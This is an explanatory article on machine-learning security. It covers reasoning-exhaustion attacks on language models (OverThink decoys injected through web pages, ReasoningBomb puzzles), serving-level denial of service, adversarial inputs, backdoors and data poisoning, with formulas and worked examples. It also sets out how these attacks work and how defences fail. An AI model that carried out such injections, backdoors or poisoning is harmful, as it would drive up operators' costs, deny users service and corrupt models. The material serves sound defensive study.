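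Newer models have not become more resistant. Under the same attack, Claude 3.7 used about 1,700 reasoning tokens, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900.

ReasoningBomb describes an attack that uses short puzzles to make models reason for as long as possible. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write the puzzles. Better puzzles would have made training slower, so they used a small network to predict the length of each victim model's reasoning instead of waiting for it to finish. Given prompts averaging 60 tokens, ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, generated an average of 17,096 tokens. The averages ranged from about 3,000 tokens for Kimi K2, which does not reason before answering, to 32,530 for Nemotron 3, close to the maximum the experimenters allowed.

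Difficult but honest questions also draw long responses. Problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition drew 11,926 tokens from the same ten models, and the attack drew only about 1.4 times as many. This similarity makes the attack hard to detect. In a test with longer puzzles, which averaged 375 tokens, a filter that checked both the prompt and the start of the response caught only 1.6% of attempts, because a long puzzle looks like a long homework question.

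### What the attacker pays and what the victim pays

Whether these attacks are cheap for the attacker depends largely on how the provider bills. Suppose tokens cost a provider $10 per million, the price Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5's output. A 60-token ReasoningBomb prompt with a 17,096-token response costs the provider about 17 cents. An attacker on a $20 monthly subscription who sends 100 of these prompts a day for 30 days costs the provider about $515, nearly 26 times the fee. If the provider charges by the token instead, the attacker pays the $515 and loses the cost advantage.

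OverThink avoids that problem because someone other than the attacker sends the question. A company that runs a free chatbot on GPT-5, for example, pays for the model by the token. On questions that require looking up web pages, the general decoy raised GPT-5's reasoning from about 560 tokens to 3,610. The extra 3,050 tokens cost about three cents. If 100,000 people ask questions that lead the chatbot to the doctored page, the company's bill rises by $3,050. The attacker pays only to find and plant the decoy.

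The $10 is a selling price, so the provider's real cost is probably lower. A larger bill also doesn't mean a loss of service. Users of the imaginary chatbot might wait a few seconds longer and never learn of the attack. This counts as an availability attack only if the delay makes the chatbot unusable or the company hits a spending limit and switches it off.

### When one slow request delays everybody

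An availability attack that crashes a system affects all its users at once. Whether resource exhaustion does the same depends on how the server shares its hardware, and the published results conflict.

Liu and colleagues simulated a server with eight processors that handled one request at a time, in order of arrival. With responses capped at 32,000 tokens, malicious requests that made up 10% of the traffic took 64.3% of the computing time. The server completed 4.28 honest requests a minute, down from 8.52. The arithmetic is simple. If a share p of requests is malicious and each takes m times as long as an honest one, then:

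malicious share of computing time = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and m = 16, the result is 64%. In the simulation, malicious requests took 20.7% of the time even when they made up 1% of all requests.

But most modern servers use continuous batching instead of working through requests one by one. The server advances many requests together, one token at a time, and admits a new request as soon as another finishes. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing long-output attack on such a server, which handled up to 16 requests together. Even when between half and three quarters of the requests were malicious, honest users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7% longer. Each long request occupied only its own place in the batch and left the others free.

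Wang and colleagues also proved a limit on the delay in this situation. As long as the server has spare memory and is not close to full load, the average extra wait for an honest user is at most the time needed to read the attacker's prompt, divided by the number of places in the batch. The length of the attacker's output does not affect this limit.

While a server runs a request, it keeps intermediate results for each of the request's tokens in memory shared by all users. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that first fills this memory with long outputs. New requests then have to queue, and if the first in line is too big for the remaining space, smaller ones wait behind it. The attacker then sends additional small requests, which force the server to interrupt running work, discard its stored results and compute them again later.

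The average wait for a first token rose from 0.15 to 11.05 seconds with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. With Gemma 3 12B, it rose more than 700-fold, from 0.13 to 97.83 seconds, and the attacker's tokens would have cost 67 cents at the assumed prices.

The same experiments show that older attacks can do more harm than the first test implies. One of them, aimed at Gemma 3 on a single processor, increased the average wait from 0.13 seconds to 10.55. The server interrupted running requests 3,179 times in that test, so its memory must have been full. Long outputs can therefore delay everyone on a small or busy server but hardly anyone on a large, quiet one. Ordinary users' requests also help the attacker because they use up memory. Wang and colleagues estimated that attacking at busy times could cut the cost by 40%.

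A slower model also does not always mean a slower service. Gu and colleagues point out in their survey of latency attacks that the effect depends on how much of the total time the model takes, how much delay the system can tolerate and what it does when an answer is late. If one stage takes 10 of a system's 100 milliseconds, making that stage ten times slower brings the total to 190 milliseconds. A chatbot's users would not notice the added delay, but it could matter in a car.

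Queues can turn a moderate slowdown into an outage. Suppose a server can handle ten requests a minute and receives eight. If an attack reduces its capacity for legitimate requests to six a minute, the queue grows by two every minute. After an hour, 120 requests are waiting, and the last of them will wait 20 minutes, by which time most users would have given up.

### Is this just an engineering problem?

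Engineers have dealt with overloaded servers for decades, and sceptics argue that rate limits, output caps and spare machines can handle these attacks too. The measurements partly support this argument, but each defence gives incomplete protection and has drawbacks for honest users.

Rate limits restrict how many requests an account can send in a given time. They stop floods of requests and hinder the search for inputs that take a lot of computation. Shumailov and colleagues assumed there was no limit, and sent about 200,000 queries in their tests of a commercial translator. But rate limits do little against someone who sends a few requests that each take a great deal of computation, and an attacker can spread requests over several accounts. Limiting the memory each customer can use across all their accounts would stop the memory-filling attack from that customer, but it would also restrict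 an honest firm that needs to process many long documents at once.

Output caps set a maximum length for each response. In the one-at-a-time simulation by Liu and colleagues, lower caps reduced the damage but did not remove it. These are the results when 10% of requests were malicious:

| Cap on response | Honest requests per minute, no attack | Honest requests per minute, under attack | Malicious share of computing time |
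|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.65 | 6.90 | 27.4% |
| 8,000 tokens | 8.69 | 5.73 | 43.0% |
| 16,000 tokens | 7.89 | 4.36 | 57.2% |
| 32,000 tokens | 8.52 | 4.28 | 64.3% |

The competition problems needed nearly 12,000 tokens on average, so the lowest cap, 4,000, would cut off many honest users before they got an answer. Some of them would still have to pay for the tokens. This defense would make the service partly unavailable to the people with the hardest questions.

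The cap also has to apply to the quantity that the attack increases. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work that enters a computationally intensive stage from limits on the results that leave it. In OverThink's o1 experiment with web pages, the decoy increased the hidden reasoning 13-fold, but the visible answer averaged about 70 tokens with or without it, so a cap on visible answers would not have limited the extra reasoning.

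Screening the input has had mixed results. Three commercial or open-source filters for malicious prompts failed to flag the OverThink decoys, which contain nothing forbidden. Kumar and colleagues then had another model remove irrelevant material from the victim model's input. This eliminated the extra reasoning when the decoy was closely woven into the text, but it also removed useful information, and accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. Paraphrasing the text worked better. The general decoy had increased reasoning about sixfold, but after paraphrasing, the model used less reasoning than it did with no attack. Accuracy was 50%, ten points below normal. Kumar and colleagues describe the existing defences as largely ineffective, which seems too harsh on paraphrasing, although the operator has to pay to run a second model.

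Spare capacity works against these attacks if the operator has enough of it. When Wang and colleagues kept their attack at the same strength and spread the model over four processors instead of two, the delays fell sharply. With eight, the attack failed. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the attack halved the honest throughput, so the operator would need about twice as many machines to restore it. Those machines cost money even on days when nobody attacks, and a determined attacker can send more requests.

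A cheaper defense is to change the order in which the server takes requests. If small requests can pass a large one that is waiting for memory, or if each customer gets an equal turn, most of the queueing caused by the memory-filling attack disappears. However, requests already running still slow one another down, and strictly equal turns can leave honest users with long documents waiting indefinitely. The server that Wang and colleagues attacked, vLLM with its default settings, used none of these protections.

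So the sceptics are right that a well-run service can prevent most long outages from resource exhaustion. That lowers T, and it lowers P for attackers who need many attempts. It doesn't help users of services whose operators haven't changed the settings, and small operators are least able to buy spare machines.

### Where OWASP ranks the two risks

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has a top ten for applications built on language models. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, "data and model poisoning" fifth and "unbounded consumption" sixth. Unbounded consumption covers excessive use of a model that leads to denial of service, poor performance or financial loss.

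Invicti, which sells security-testing software, reports that OWASP ranked poisoning fourth and unbounded consumption tenth in the previous edition of its list, so the gap between them has shrunk from six places to one. OWASP also rewrote the consumption entry to stress the difference between the attacker's costs and the victim's, and the resources that reasoning models can use up.

According to Invicti's account, the ranking drew on a vote and on incident data, which fully agreed on only one entry, the disclosure of sensitive information. The vote has the same weakness as the 2020 survey of 28 organisations, because it records what people worry about. Incident data are better evidence, but they favour problems that victims notice, and a runaway bill is much easier to notice than a backdoor. The top entry, prompt injection, also includes some of the harm described in the sixth, unbounded consumption,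 which complicates the comparison. OverThink, for example, is a prompt injection attack that causes unbounded consumption.

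## The case that the attacker's aim matters more than the point of attack

Suppose a driverless car runs a stop sign and causes a collision because its software classifies the sign as a speed limit. The collision is the same whether an attacker planted a backdoor in the classifier's training data or shone coloured light on the sign that afternoon. If an attacker instead makes the classifier so unreliable that the owner takes the car off the road, the loss is different, but it again depends little on whether the attacker corrupted the training data or the camera's view.

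On this view, harm depends mainly on what the attacker wants the system to do. In the formula P × (D × T + R), the aim determines most of D, the damage per hour, while the point of attack mostly affects P, the chance of success.

### How Microsoft rated attacks in 2019

The best evidence for this view comes from the same Microsoft guidance in which Marshall and colleagues called poisoning the greatest threat. They compared each attack to a familiar kind of computer attack and rated its severity, with Critical as the highest rating and Important as the second highest.

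| Attack | Point of attack | Traditional parallel | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted misclassification (an altered input gets the label the attacker wants) | Running system | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| Targeted poisoning | Training | Trojaned host that keeps the attacker on the network | Critical |
| Backdoor planted by an outside trainer | Training | Compromised software supplier or update | Critical |
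| Random misclassification (any wrong label will do) | Running system | Non-persistent denial of service | Important |
| Confidence reduction (the model becomes less sure of correct answers) | Running system | Non-persistent denial of service | Important |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Training | Authenticated denial of service against a high-value asset | Important |

The severity ratings depend on the attacker's aim. Attacks that produce an error the attacker chose are rated Critical, and attacks that only make the model worse are rated Important, whether they happen during training or afterwards.

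Poisoning can be the "greatest" threat even if other attacks are just as severe. Severity describes the damage from one successful attack, while the warning about poisoning was about weak defences and unvetted data. If two attacks are equally severe, the one more likely to succeed can still be the bigger worry.

This explanation is incomplete, because poor detection also lengthens T, the time the damage lasts, and T is part of severity. The parallels reflect duration, since the targeted poisoner stays on the network while random misclassification is "non-persistent", but the ratings don't reflect it, perhaps because the scale has too few levels to show the difference.

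The ratings may also be weaker evidence about machine learning than they seem. In Microsoft's current severity scale for Windows, denial of service against a server or a personal computer never rates above Important. If the same rule applied in 2019, random misclassification could not have been rated Critical once Marshall and colleagues had compared it to denial of service. In that case, the table reflects a general judgement that losing control of a system is worse than losing its use. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, by contrast, weights integrity and availability equally.

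The Windows scale also shows that harm depends on more than the attacker's aim. An attack that forces the owner of a personal computer to reinstall the system can be rated Important, one that forces a reboot is Moderate, and one that only requires restarting a program is Low. All three attackers want to stop the machine from working, but some of the damage takes more time and effort to repair.

### What Microsoft's later ratings depend on

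A companion list for sorting reports of flaws, also by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), now refers readers to a newer classification, which Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced. The classification put altered inputs and poisoning in separate categories but applied nearly the same test to both. Severity depended on how the product used the manipulated answer or model. An attack that affected only the attacker was out of scope, and one that could affect other users got a higher rating.

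This test only partly supports the view. Under it, poisoning gets no extra weight for happening during training, but the result depends on who suffers rather than on what the attacker wants.

On 16 September 2025, Microsoft removed the poisoning category, "Model Manipulation", from the awards in its *Copilot Bounty Program*, which pays researchers for finding flaws in the company's AI assistant. The program's change log says the removal was made to match the classification and gives no other reason. The removal does not show that Microsoft considers poisoning harmless, because the company reserves the right to rate flaws that its lists leave out.

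In the current version, Microsoft rates an altered input Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user clicking anything. If the user has to click, the rating falls to Important. Microsoft rates prompt injection the same way. These criteria suit an assistant that can read people's email better than they suit a road-sign classifier, whose worst mistake steals no data. They also don't depend on consequences alone, since requiring a click affects how easily the attack reaches its victim.

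The AI classification has no entry for denial of service. In 2023 Microsoft said that its existing denial-of-service category already covered attacks that make a model respond slowly. Microsoft's severity scale for online services concerns ordinary software, but it is a cleaner test of the view than the 2019 table. One of its examples is a flaw in servers that rebuild program objects from data sent by a stranger. Microsoft rates the flaw Critical if it lets an attacker without an account run code in another customer's part of the service, Moderate if it takes the server down, and Low if it only produces an error message. The attacker gets in the same way each time, so only the result can explain the different ratings.

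Microsoft judges some denial-of-service attacks that need few resources case by case, and its Copilot programme normally pays nothing for reports of them, compared with up to $30,000 for other flaws. This may be because researchers testing such attacks could interrupt the service for everyone else, not because outages matter less to Microsoft. Microsoft (2026) said in May that it was not changing its severity criteria for the time being.

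### How an adversarial input works

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce its error on fixed examples. An attacker who makes an adversarial input does the reverse, keeping θ fixed and adjusting the input x to increase the error. The simplest method takes one step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ ℓ(h(x; θ), y))

Here ∇ₓ ℓ is the gradient of the error with respect to the input. For each value in x, it gives the rate at which the error rises as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the change. Every pixel therefore moves by ε in the direction that increases the error.

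As an invented example, take a classifier that looks at four brightness values between 0 and 1 and calculates:

score = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄

A positive score means "stop sign" and a negative one means "speed limit". The attack goes as follows:

1. A photograph of a stop sign has the values (0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2). Its score is 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.4, which the usual formula converts into 60% confidence in "stop sign".
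2. The attacker calculates the gradient of the error, which is about (−0.8, 1.2, −0.4, 0.8).
3. The signs are (−1, +1, −1, +1). With ε = 0.1, the altered photograph has the values (0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3).
4. The new score is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the classifier now reports a speed-limit sign with 60% confidence.

No value moved by more than 0.1, but every change lowered the score, for a total drop of 0.8, or 0.4 times the average size of the weights in the formula. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Changing each by 0.01 could move a similar classifier's score by about 31 times the average size of its weights, which is why changes too small to see can be enough to change its decision.

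Neural networks are nonlinear, so attackers usually take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, they move it back to the limit. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that this method cut the accuracy of an ordinary network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs from 93.07% to 2.25%, although no pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 255.

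The method above accepts any wrong answer. An attacker who wants a particular answer, t, moves the input in the direction that reduces the error for t:

x′ = x − ε × sign(∇ₓ ℓ(h(x; θ), t))

Random and targeted misclassification thus need the same access and almost the same calculation, but in 2019 Microsoft rated the random attack Important and the targeted one Critical. This is good evidence that Microsoft was rating the attacker's aim.

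The example also shows a problem with rating attacks by the attacker's aim. The imaginary classifier has only two labels, so any wrong answer is also the one an attacker would choose, and one attack would deserve both ratings. Even with a hundred labels, a car may fail to stop whether it mistakes the stop sign for a speed limit sign or for an advertisement. The harm depends on what the system does with the wrong answer, and the attacker's aim is only a rough guide to that.

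### Attacks that use only the model's answers

The formula requires the gradient, and an attacker needs the model's parameters to calculate it exactly. Eykholt and colleagues describe several methods that don't require the parameters.

If the system reports its confidence, an attacker can change an input slightly and observe the effect. In the example, raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, which reveals that the first weight is 2. Doing this for every value in a real image takes thousands of queries, so the Square attack instead makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. Other attacks work even if the system returns only a label. An attacker can also train a substitute model on the target's outputs and use the substitute's gradient to alter an input, which may also fool the target.

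Eykholt and colleagues counted how many queries each attack needed before their CIFAR-10 network made a mistake. On the ordinary network, the gradient attack needed about 7 on average and the Square attack about 63. The averages rose to 21 and 72 on a network that had gone through adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial inputs and train the network to label them correctly.

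These queries are easy to spot because each is almost identical to the last. The team added a detector that stored the previous 50 queries and raised an alarm when a new query was a near-duplicate of one of them. The Square attack then succeeded before the alarm in only 24 of 100 trials against the ordinary network and 13 against the adversarially trained one.

Attackers can hide their queries among ordinary ones. Against the adversarially trained network, sending 35 rounds of ordinary images between attack rounds raised the gradient attack's success rate from 7 in 100 to 25 in 100, and with longer gaps it nearly always succeeded. But the attacker has to guess how many past queries the detector stores, and the extra queries take time and may cost money. An attacker can avoid most of these problems by practising offline on a substitute model, which Marshall and colleagues warned may leave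 no suspicious traffic at all.

### How far defences have come

Adversarial training is still the main way to make the model itself more resistant, and it has become much better without solving the problem. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each one with the same set of four attacks. These are the results for the most resistant model on each of three sets of photographs:

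| Photographs | Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, under attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

The attacks still defeated the best defence on about one in five of the pictures it normally got right in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and about two in five in CIFAR-100. An ordinary network fails on nearly all of them.

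The defence also causes mistakes when nobody is attacking. Bunzel compared each defended model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. The defended models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less on ImageNet.

Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets every attacked picture wrong, and all mistakes do equal harm. The defended model is 75.3 percentage points more accurate on attacked pictures and 5.9 points less accurate on the rest, so it makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers send more than about 7% of the pictures. Few services face that many attacks, but a mistake chosen by an attacker can do far more harm than an ordinary one, and the defence is then worthwhile at a lower rate of attack.

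The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may not include the best current defences. The tests also cover only small changes to pixel values, so they do not show how well the models would perform when a sticker covers a tenth of a road sign.

### Adversarial inputs and backdoor triggers compared

An adversarial input and a backdoor trigger can produce exactly the same wrong answer. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, described both as solutions to one problem. In slightly simplified form, the attacker chooses an altered input x′ and altered parameters θ′ to make this quantity as small as possible:

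ℓ(h(x′; θ′), t)

The altered input has to stay close to the original, and the altered model has to behave normally on other inputs. An attacker who can change only the input x produces an adversarial input, while one who can change only the model's parameters θ produces a poisoned model. A backdoor attack changes both and uses the same trigger for every input.

The attacker wants the same answer, t, in every version of the attack, which supports the view that the aim matters more than the point of attack. The point of attack determines what the attacker has to give up. Larger changes to the input make it look less like the original, and larger changes to the model cause more errors on inputs the attacker meant to leave alone.

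Backdoor and adversarial attacks also resemble each other inside the network. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that adversarial inputs made for a backdoored model activated the same neurons as images containing the trigger. The search for adversarial inputs had probably found the weakness that the attacker planted.

One defence can work against both adversarial inputs and backdoor triggers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, analysed a method that adds random noise to copies of an input and averages the model's answers. It works as long as the alteration to the input is small compared with the noise, so an attacker who knows the noise level can get around it by planting a bigger trigger.

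The main difference between adversarial inputs and backdoors is how easily an attacker can repeat the attack. According to *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), an attacker using adversarial inputs has to analyse the model to find features it already associates with the wanted answer, whereas a backdoor attacker adds such a feature during training. The search usually has to be repeated for each input, while a backdoor trigger works on any input. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) adds that triggers also survive changes in viewpoint and lighting better than adversarial inputs do.

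*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that some adversarial alterations work on many inputs and carry over to other models, so the contrast is not absolute. But a backdoor attacker designs the trigger to work on every input and in every model trained on the poisoned data.

The difference in harm between the two methods depends partly on how many wrong answers the attacker wants. The Square attack needs an average of 63 queries for each one, so getting 1,000 wrong answers from an ordinary network takes about 63,000 queries, unless one alteration works for many pictures. An attacker who has planted a backdoor doesn't need to search for alterations, and the trigger can be almost perfectly reliable, as in the BadNets experiment on handwritten digits. If the attacker needs only one wrong answer, the victim suffers about the same harm from either method, and planting a backdoor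 may not be worth the trouble.

A backdoor can also give its owner a private advantage. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a bank hires a dishonest firm to train a model that approves loans. The firm sells applicants a way to guarantee approval by making a tiny change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The change depends on a secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from an honestly trained one.

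Such a change can also be much smaller than a natural adversarial one. For an input with d values, Goldwasser and colleagues give its size as roughly a small power of d, compared with √d for a natural adversarial change. With 10,000 values and a power of 0.1, the sizes are about 2.5 and 100, ignoring constant factors. Even a training method that removed every natural adversarial input would not protect the bank.

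These results apply to an attacker who carries out the training, and most poisoners have far less control than that. Goldwasser and colleagues think that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable. Their backdoors that survive a full inspection of the model exist only for simple networks with one hidden layer, and anyone who sees one altered input beside its original can then trigger the backdoor too. Secrecy also limits the attacker, because only people with the key can use the backdoor. A natural weakness could do more harm in total, because any stranger may be able to exploit it.

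The point of attack matters more when an attacker alters both the input and the model. Pang and colleagues tested this on a network that identifies skin diseases, including cancer, from photographs. They limited each kind of alteration to about a fifth of what it needed to succeed alone. Altering only the photograph produced about 25% confidence in the wrong diagnosis, altering only the model produced about 40%, and altering both produced more than 80%.

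The team then retrained the poisoned networks on adversarial inputs, which is the most effective defence against ordinary adversarial attacks. After retraining, ordinary adversarial photographs succeeded less than 40% of the time. Photographs designed together with the poisoned model succeeded nearly 80% of the time, although their largest pixel changes were only about a thirtieth as big. Two attackers who want the same wrong diagnosis can therefore have very different chances of getting it if one of them has also tampered with the model.

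## Whether poisoned data can make a system unusable

Corrupted training data can take a service down, so poisoning and loss of service are not separate threats. In an early example from 2008, Nelson and colleagues designed an attack on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. With control of 1% of the training messages, they caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

SpamBayes scores each word by comparing how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The attack messages contained huge numbers of ordinary words, so when the filter learned that the messages were spam, it also learned to distrust the words. Invented figures show why 1% can be enough. Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "meeting" appears in 100 of the legitimate ones and 5 of the spam. A simplified score is:

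word score = spam rate / (spam rate + legitimate rate)

The score for "meeting" is 0.1 / (0.1 + 2), or about 5%. If an attacker sends 100 messages that contain the word, it then appears in 105 of 5,100 spam messages, and its score rises to 51%. Most words appear in only a small share of messages, so an attacker can change thousands of scores at once with a few messages that contain all of those words.

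A spam filter that misclassifies 36% of legitimate mail does more harm than having no filter. Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) point out in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* that spam filters depend on very low false-alarm rates, so a data poisoning attack that causes this many errors effectively shuts the filter down. Such an attack is therefore also an availability attack.

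### Choosing the poison by calculation

Nelson and colleagues picked their words by reasoning about how the filter worked. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues treated the choice as a mathematical problem with two levels:

choose D_p to maximise error(D_val; θ*)

where θ* is the θ that minimises error(D_tr ∪ D_p; θ)

D_p is the poison, D_tr is the clean training data, and D_val is a separate set of ordinary examples that the attacker uses to measure the damage. The second line describes the victim's training, which finds the best parameters for the clean and poisoned data together. The first line describes the attacker's search for the poison that makes those parameters perform as badly as possible on D_val.

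An invented spam filter illustrates the two levels. It scores each message and blocks everything above the midpoint between the average legitimate score and the average spam score. Legitimate messages average 2 and nine spam messages average 8, so the cut-off is 5. The attacker adds a tenth message with score x and the label "spam". When the victim trains on it, the spam average becomes (72 + x)/10. If x is 0, the cut-off falls only to 4.6. If x is −52, it falls to 2, and the filter blocks about half of all legitimate mail. But a score of −52 would be immediately obvious if real messages never score below 0.

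For most models the inner problem has no such simple answer, and the attacker would have to retrain the model after every small change to the poison. Biggio and colleagues avoided this by attacking support vector machines, classifiers whose error function is convex, meaning it is shaped like a single bowl with no separate valleys where training can get stuck. Known equations hold at the bottom of the bowl, and the team used them to calculate how the solution would shift if a poisoned example changed slightly.

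Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and the time needed for the same calculation grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Later attackers instead ran a limited number of training steps and traced the effect of the poison back through them. Müller and colleagues tried this on small networks with seven datasets, poisoning 10% of the training data. Average accuracy fell from 96% to 88%. Flipping labels at random lowered it to 90%, so the calculation gained the attacker only two more points. On a spam dataset, accuracy fell from 88% to 79%. Many services would remain usable despite these losses.

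### Can false data do whatever false gradients can?

In federated learning, sending false updates seems much more powerful than sending false data, because an update can be any list of numbers, while poisoned data can produce only the updates that result from training on actual examples.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that the difference disappears under certain conditions. In their setting, each user n has a personal model θₙ, and all the users share a global model ρ. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

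Σ error of θₙ on user n's data + λ × Σ ‖ρ − θₙ‖²

The second part pulls the personal models and the global model towards each other, and λ sets the strength of the pull. The theorem requires the following:

- Each user's error function is convex.
- Users who supply enough honest data get a personal model as close as they like to the one they want, with high probability, whatever data the others supplied. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved this for linear and logistic regression, two simple methods of prediction.
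- The pull between models takes the squared form above or one of two related forms.
- The size of the training steps stays constant, and the attacker's false gradients settle towards a fixed value.

Under these conditions, an attacker can use false gradients to steer the global model to a particular target if and only if they can use false datasets to bring it as close to that target as they like.

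The proof goes through an intermediate attack in which the attacker pretends to want a certain personal model. Suppose each model is a single number. Ten honest users have plenty of data and all want the value 2, and the attacker wants the global model to be 5. With the squared pull, the global model is the average of the personal models, so the attacker needs a personal model of 35:

(10 × 2 + 35) / 11 = 5

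The attacker then supplies data labelled as though 35 were the right answer. By the second condition, enough such data will make the attacker's personal model settle near 35 and the global model settle near 5. In general, the attacker works out what constant false gradient would hold the global model at the target, finds a personal model that has the same effect, and creates data that trains the personal model to match it. Turning a data poisoning attack into a gradient attack is easier, because the attacker can directly send the gradients that the poisoned data would produce.

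Farhadkhani and colleagues used this method on a model that reads handwritten digits. Ten honest users held 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the global model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on, with each 9 becoming a 0. About 2,000 poisoned images, some 3% of the total, were enough to achieve this. The attack is hard to place under one aim, because the model is always wrong for everyone else, while an attacker who knows the rule can still work out the correct digits from its answers.

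The theorem sets no limit on how much false data the attacker needs or how strange it looks. The 2,000 images contained brightness values that no real image could have, and an attack restricted to possible values required far more images. The false-gradient version of the attack failed to take over the model when the experimenters replaced the squared distance with the plain distance, which limits how hard any one user can pull.

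Deep neural networks generally fall outside the theorem. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters without changing its outputs, so a user has no single preferred set of parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest that the theory still applies when developers retrain only the last layer.

### Working backwards from a harmful gradient

In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) tested whether poisoned data could do the same damage to whole neural networks. They started with a gradient that would wreck training and searched for images that would produce it.

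In plain gradient descent, each step moves the parameters against the average gradient of a batch of examples. If a share α of the batch is poisoned, the average is:

(1 − α) × honest gradient + α × poisoned gradient

If 1% of the training data is poisoned, the average poisoned gradient must be 99 times as large as the average clean gradient, and point in the opposite direction, just to cancel it. An attacker who sends gradients directly can choose any values, but one who poisons images is limited to the gradients the network would compute from them. A CIFAR-10 image also has far fewer adjustable values than a typical network has parameters.

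At every training step, the attack went as follows:

1. The attacker used the network's current parameters and a separate sample of similar photographs to estimate the honest gradient, g, and how much each of its values varied between photographs, σ.
2. The attacker calculated the harmful gradient. The most effective method, Little Is Enough, set it to g − zσ, where z controls how far it departs from the honest one.
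3. The attacker searched for images and labels whose average gradient came as close as possible to g − zσ. After each adjustment, the search moved any impossible pixel value back into the normal range.
4. The attacker added these images to the next training batch.

With plain gradient descent and 1% poison, three of four training runs diverged, meaning the parameters moved further and further from a good solution. Poisoned data can therefore leave a neural network doing no better than guessing. Two other poisoning methods, designed to reverse the gradient from the clean data or turn it sideways, mostly just slowed training at 1% poison.

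The team then repeated the test with Adam, a training method that rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients. The poison no longer made training collapse. The table gives the best accuracy the network reached and, in brackets, how many passes through the data it took to get there.

| Share of poison | Reversing the gradient | Turning it sideways | Little Is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
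| None | 67.1% (4) | 67.1% (4) | 67.1% (4) |
| 1% | 66.4% (5) | 66.4% (5) | 66.3% (6) |
| 5% | 66.5% (7) | 65.3% (7) | 66.3% (7) |
| 10% | 63.6% (19) | 63.9% (14) | 65.7% (10) |
| 20% | 61.2% (34) | 62.5% (17) | 62.1% (22) |

At worst, training took more than eight times as long and the model lost about six points of accuracy. This raises the developer's costs but does not make the finished model useless.

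Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that data poisoning covers the same range of severity as gradient attacks. Their results support this for plain gradient descent but not for Adam. With Adam, false gradients at 1% cut accuracy to about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes, while accuracy stayed above 61% with 20% of images poisoned. The poison also affected a small vision transformer, a newer type of image network, but less successfully and only at higher levels. Developers mostly train vision transformers with methods like Adam.

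Filtering gradients with Multi-Krum, which discards those far from the rest, was only a partial defence. Even with the filter set to tolerate up to 10% malicious gradients, about 91% of the poisoned images passed it, so the Little Is Enough attack still reduced accuracy drastically with 5% poison. Tighter limits on the images' appearance and stopping training early each weakened the attack.

The attacker in these experiments sees the network's parameters throughout training, knows how the developer updates them and contributes new images at every step. Bouaziz and colleagues call this threat model impractical for now. In ordinary federated learning, an attacker with this access would rarely bother to poison images, because participants calculate their own gradients and can submit false ones. The attack makes the most sense where a developer calculates the gradients centrally but shares the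 current model with outsiders and keeps accepting their data.

### An attacker who can only change labels

A follow-up study, *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025), restricts the attacker to changing the labels of some existing examples. The attacker cannot alter images, add new ones or send gradients, but still sees the model and can choose new labels in every round.

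The attacker chooses labels that make this quantity as small as possible:

⟨honest gradient, gradient with the flipped labels⟩

The brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two gradients point the same way and negative when they point in opposite ways. For each example, the attacker finds the false label that would lower the total most, then flips the labels that give the largest reductions until the budget runs out. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that, for a simple classifier trained on the average of all gradients, no other choice does better within a single round. The proof does not cover the whole of training, where a choice that is worse in one round might do more damage later.

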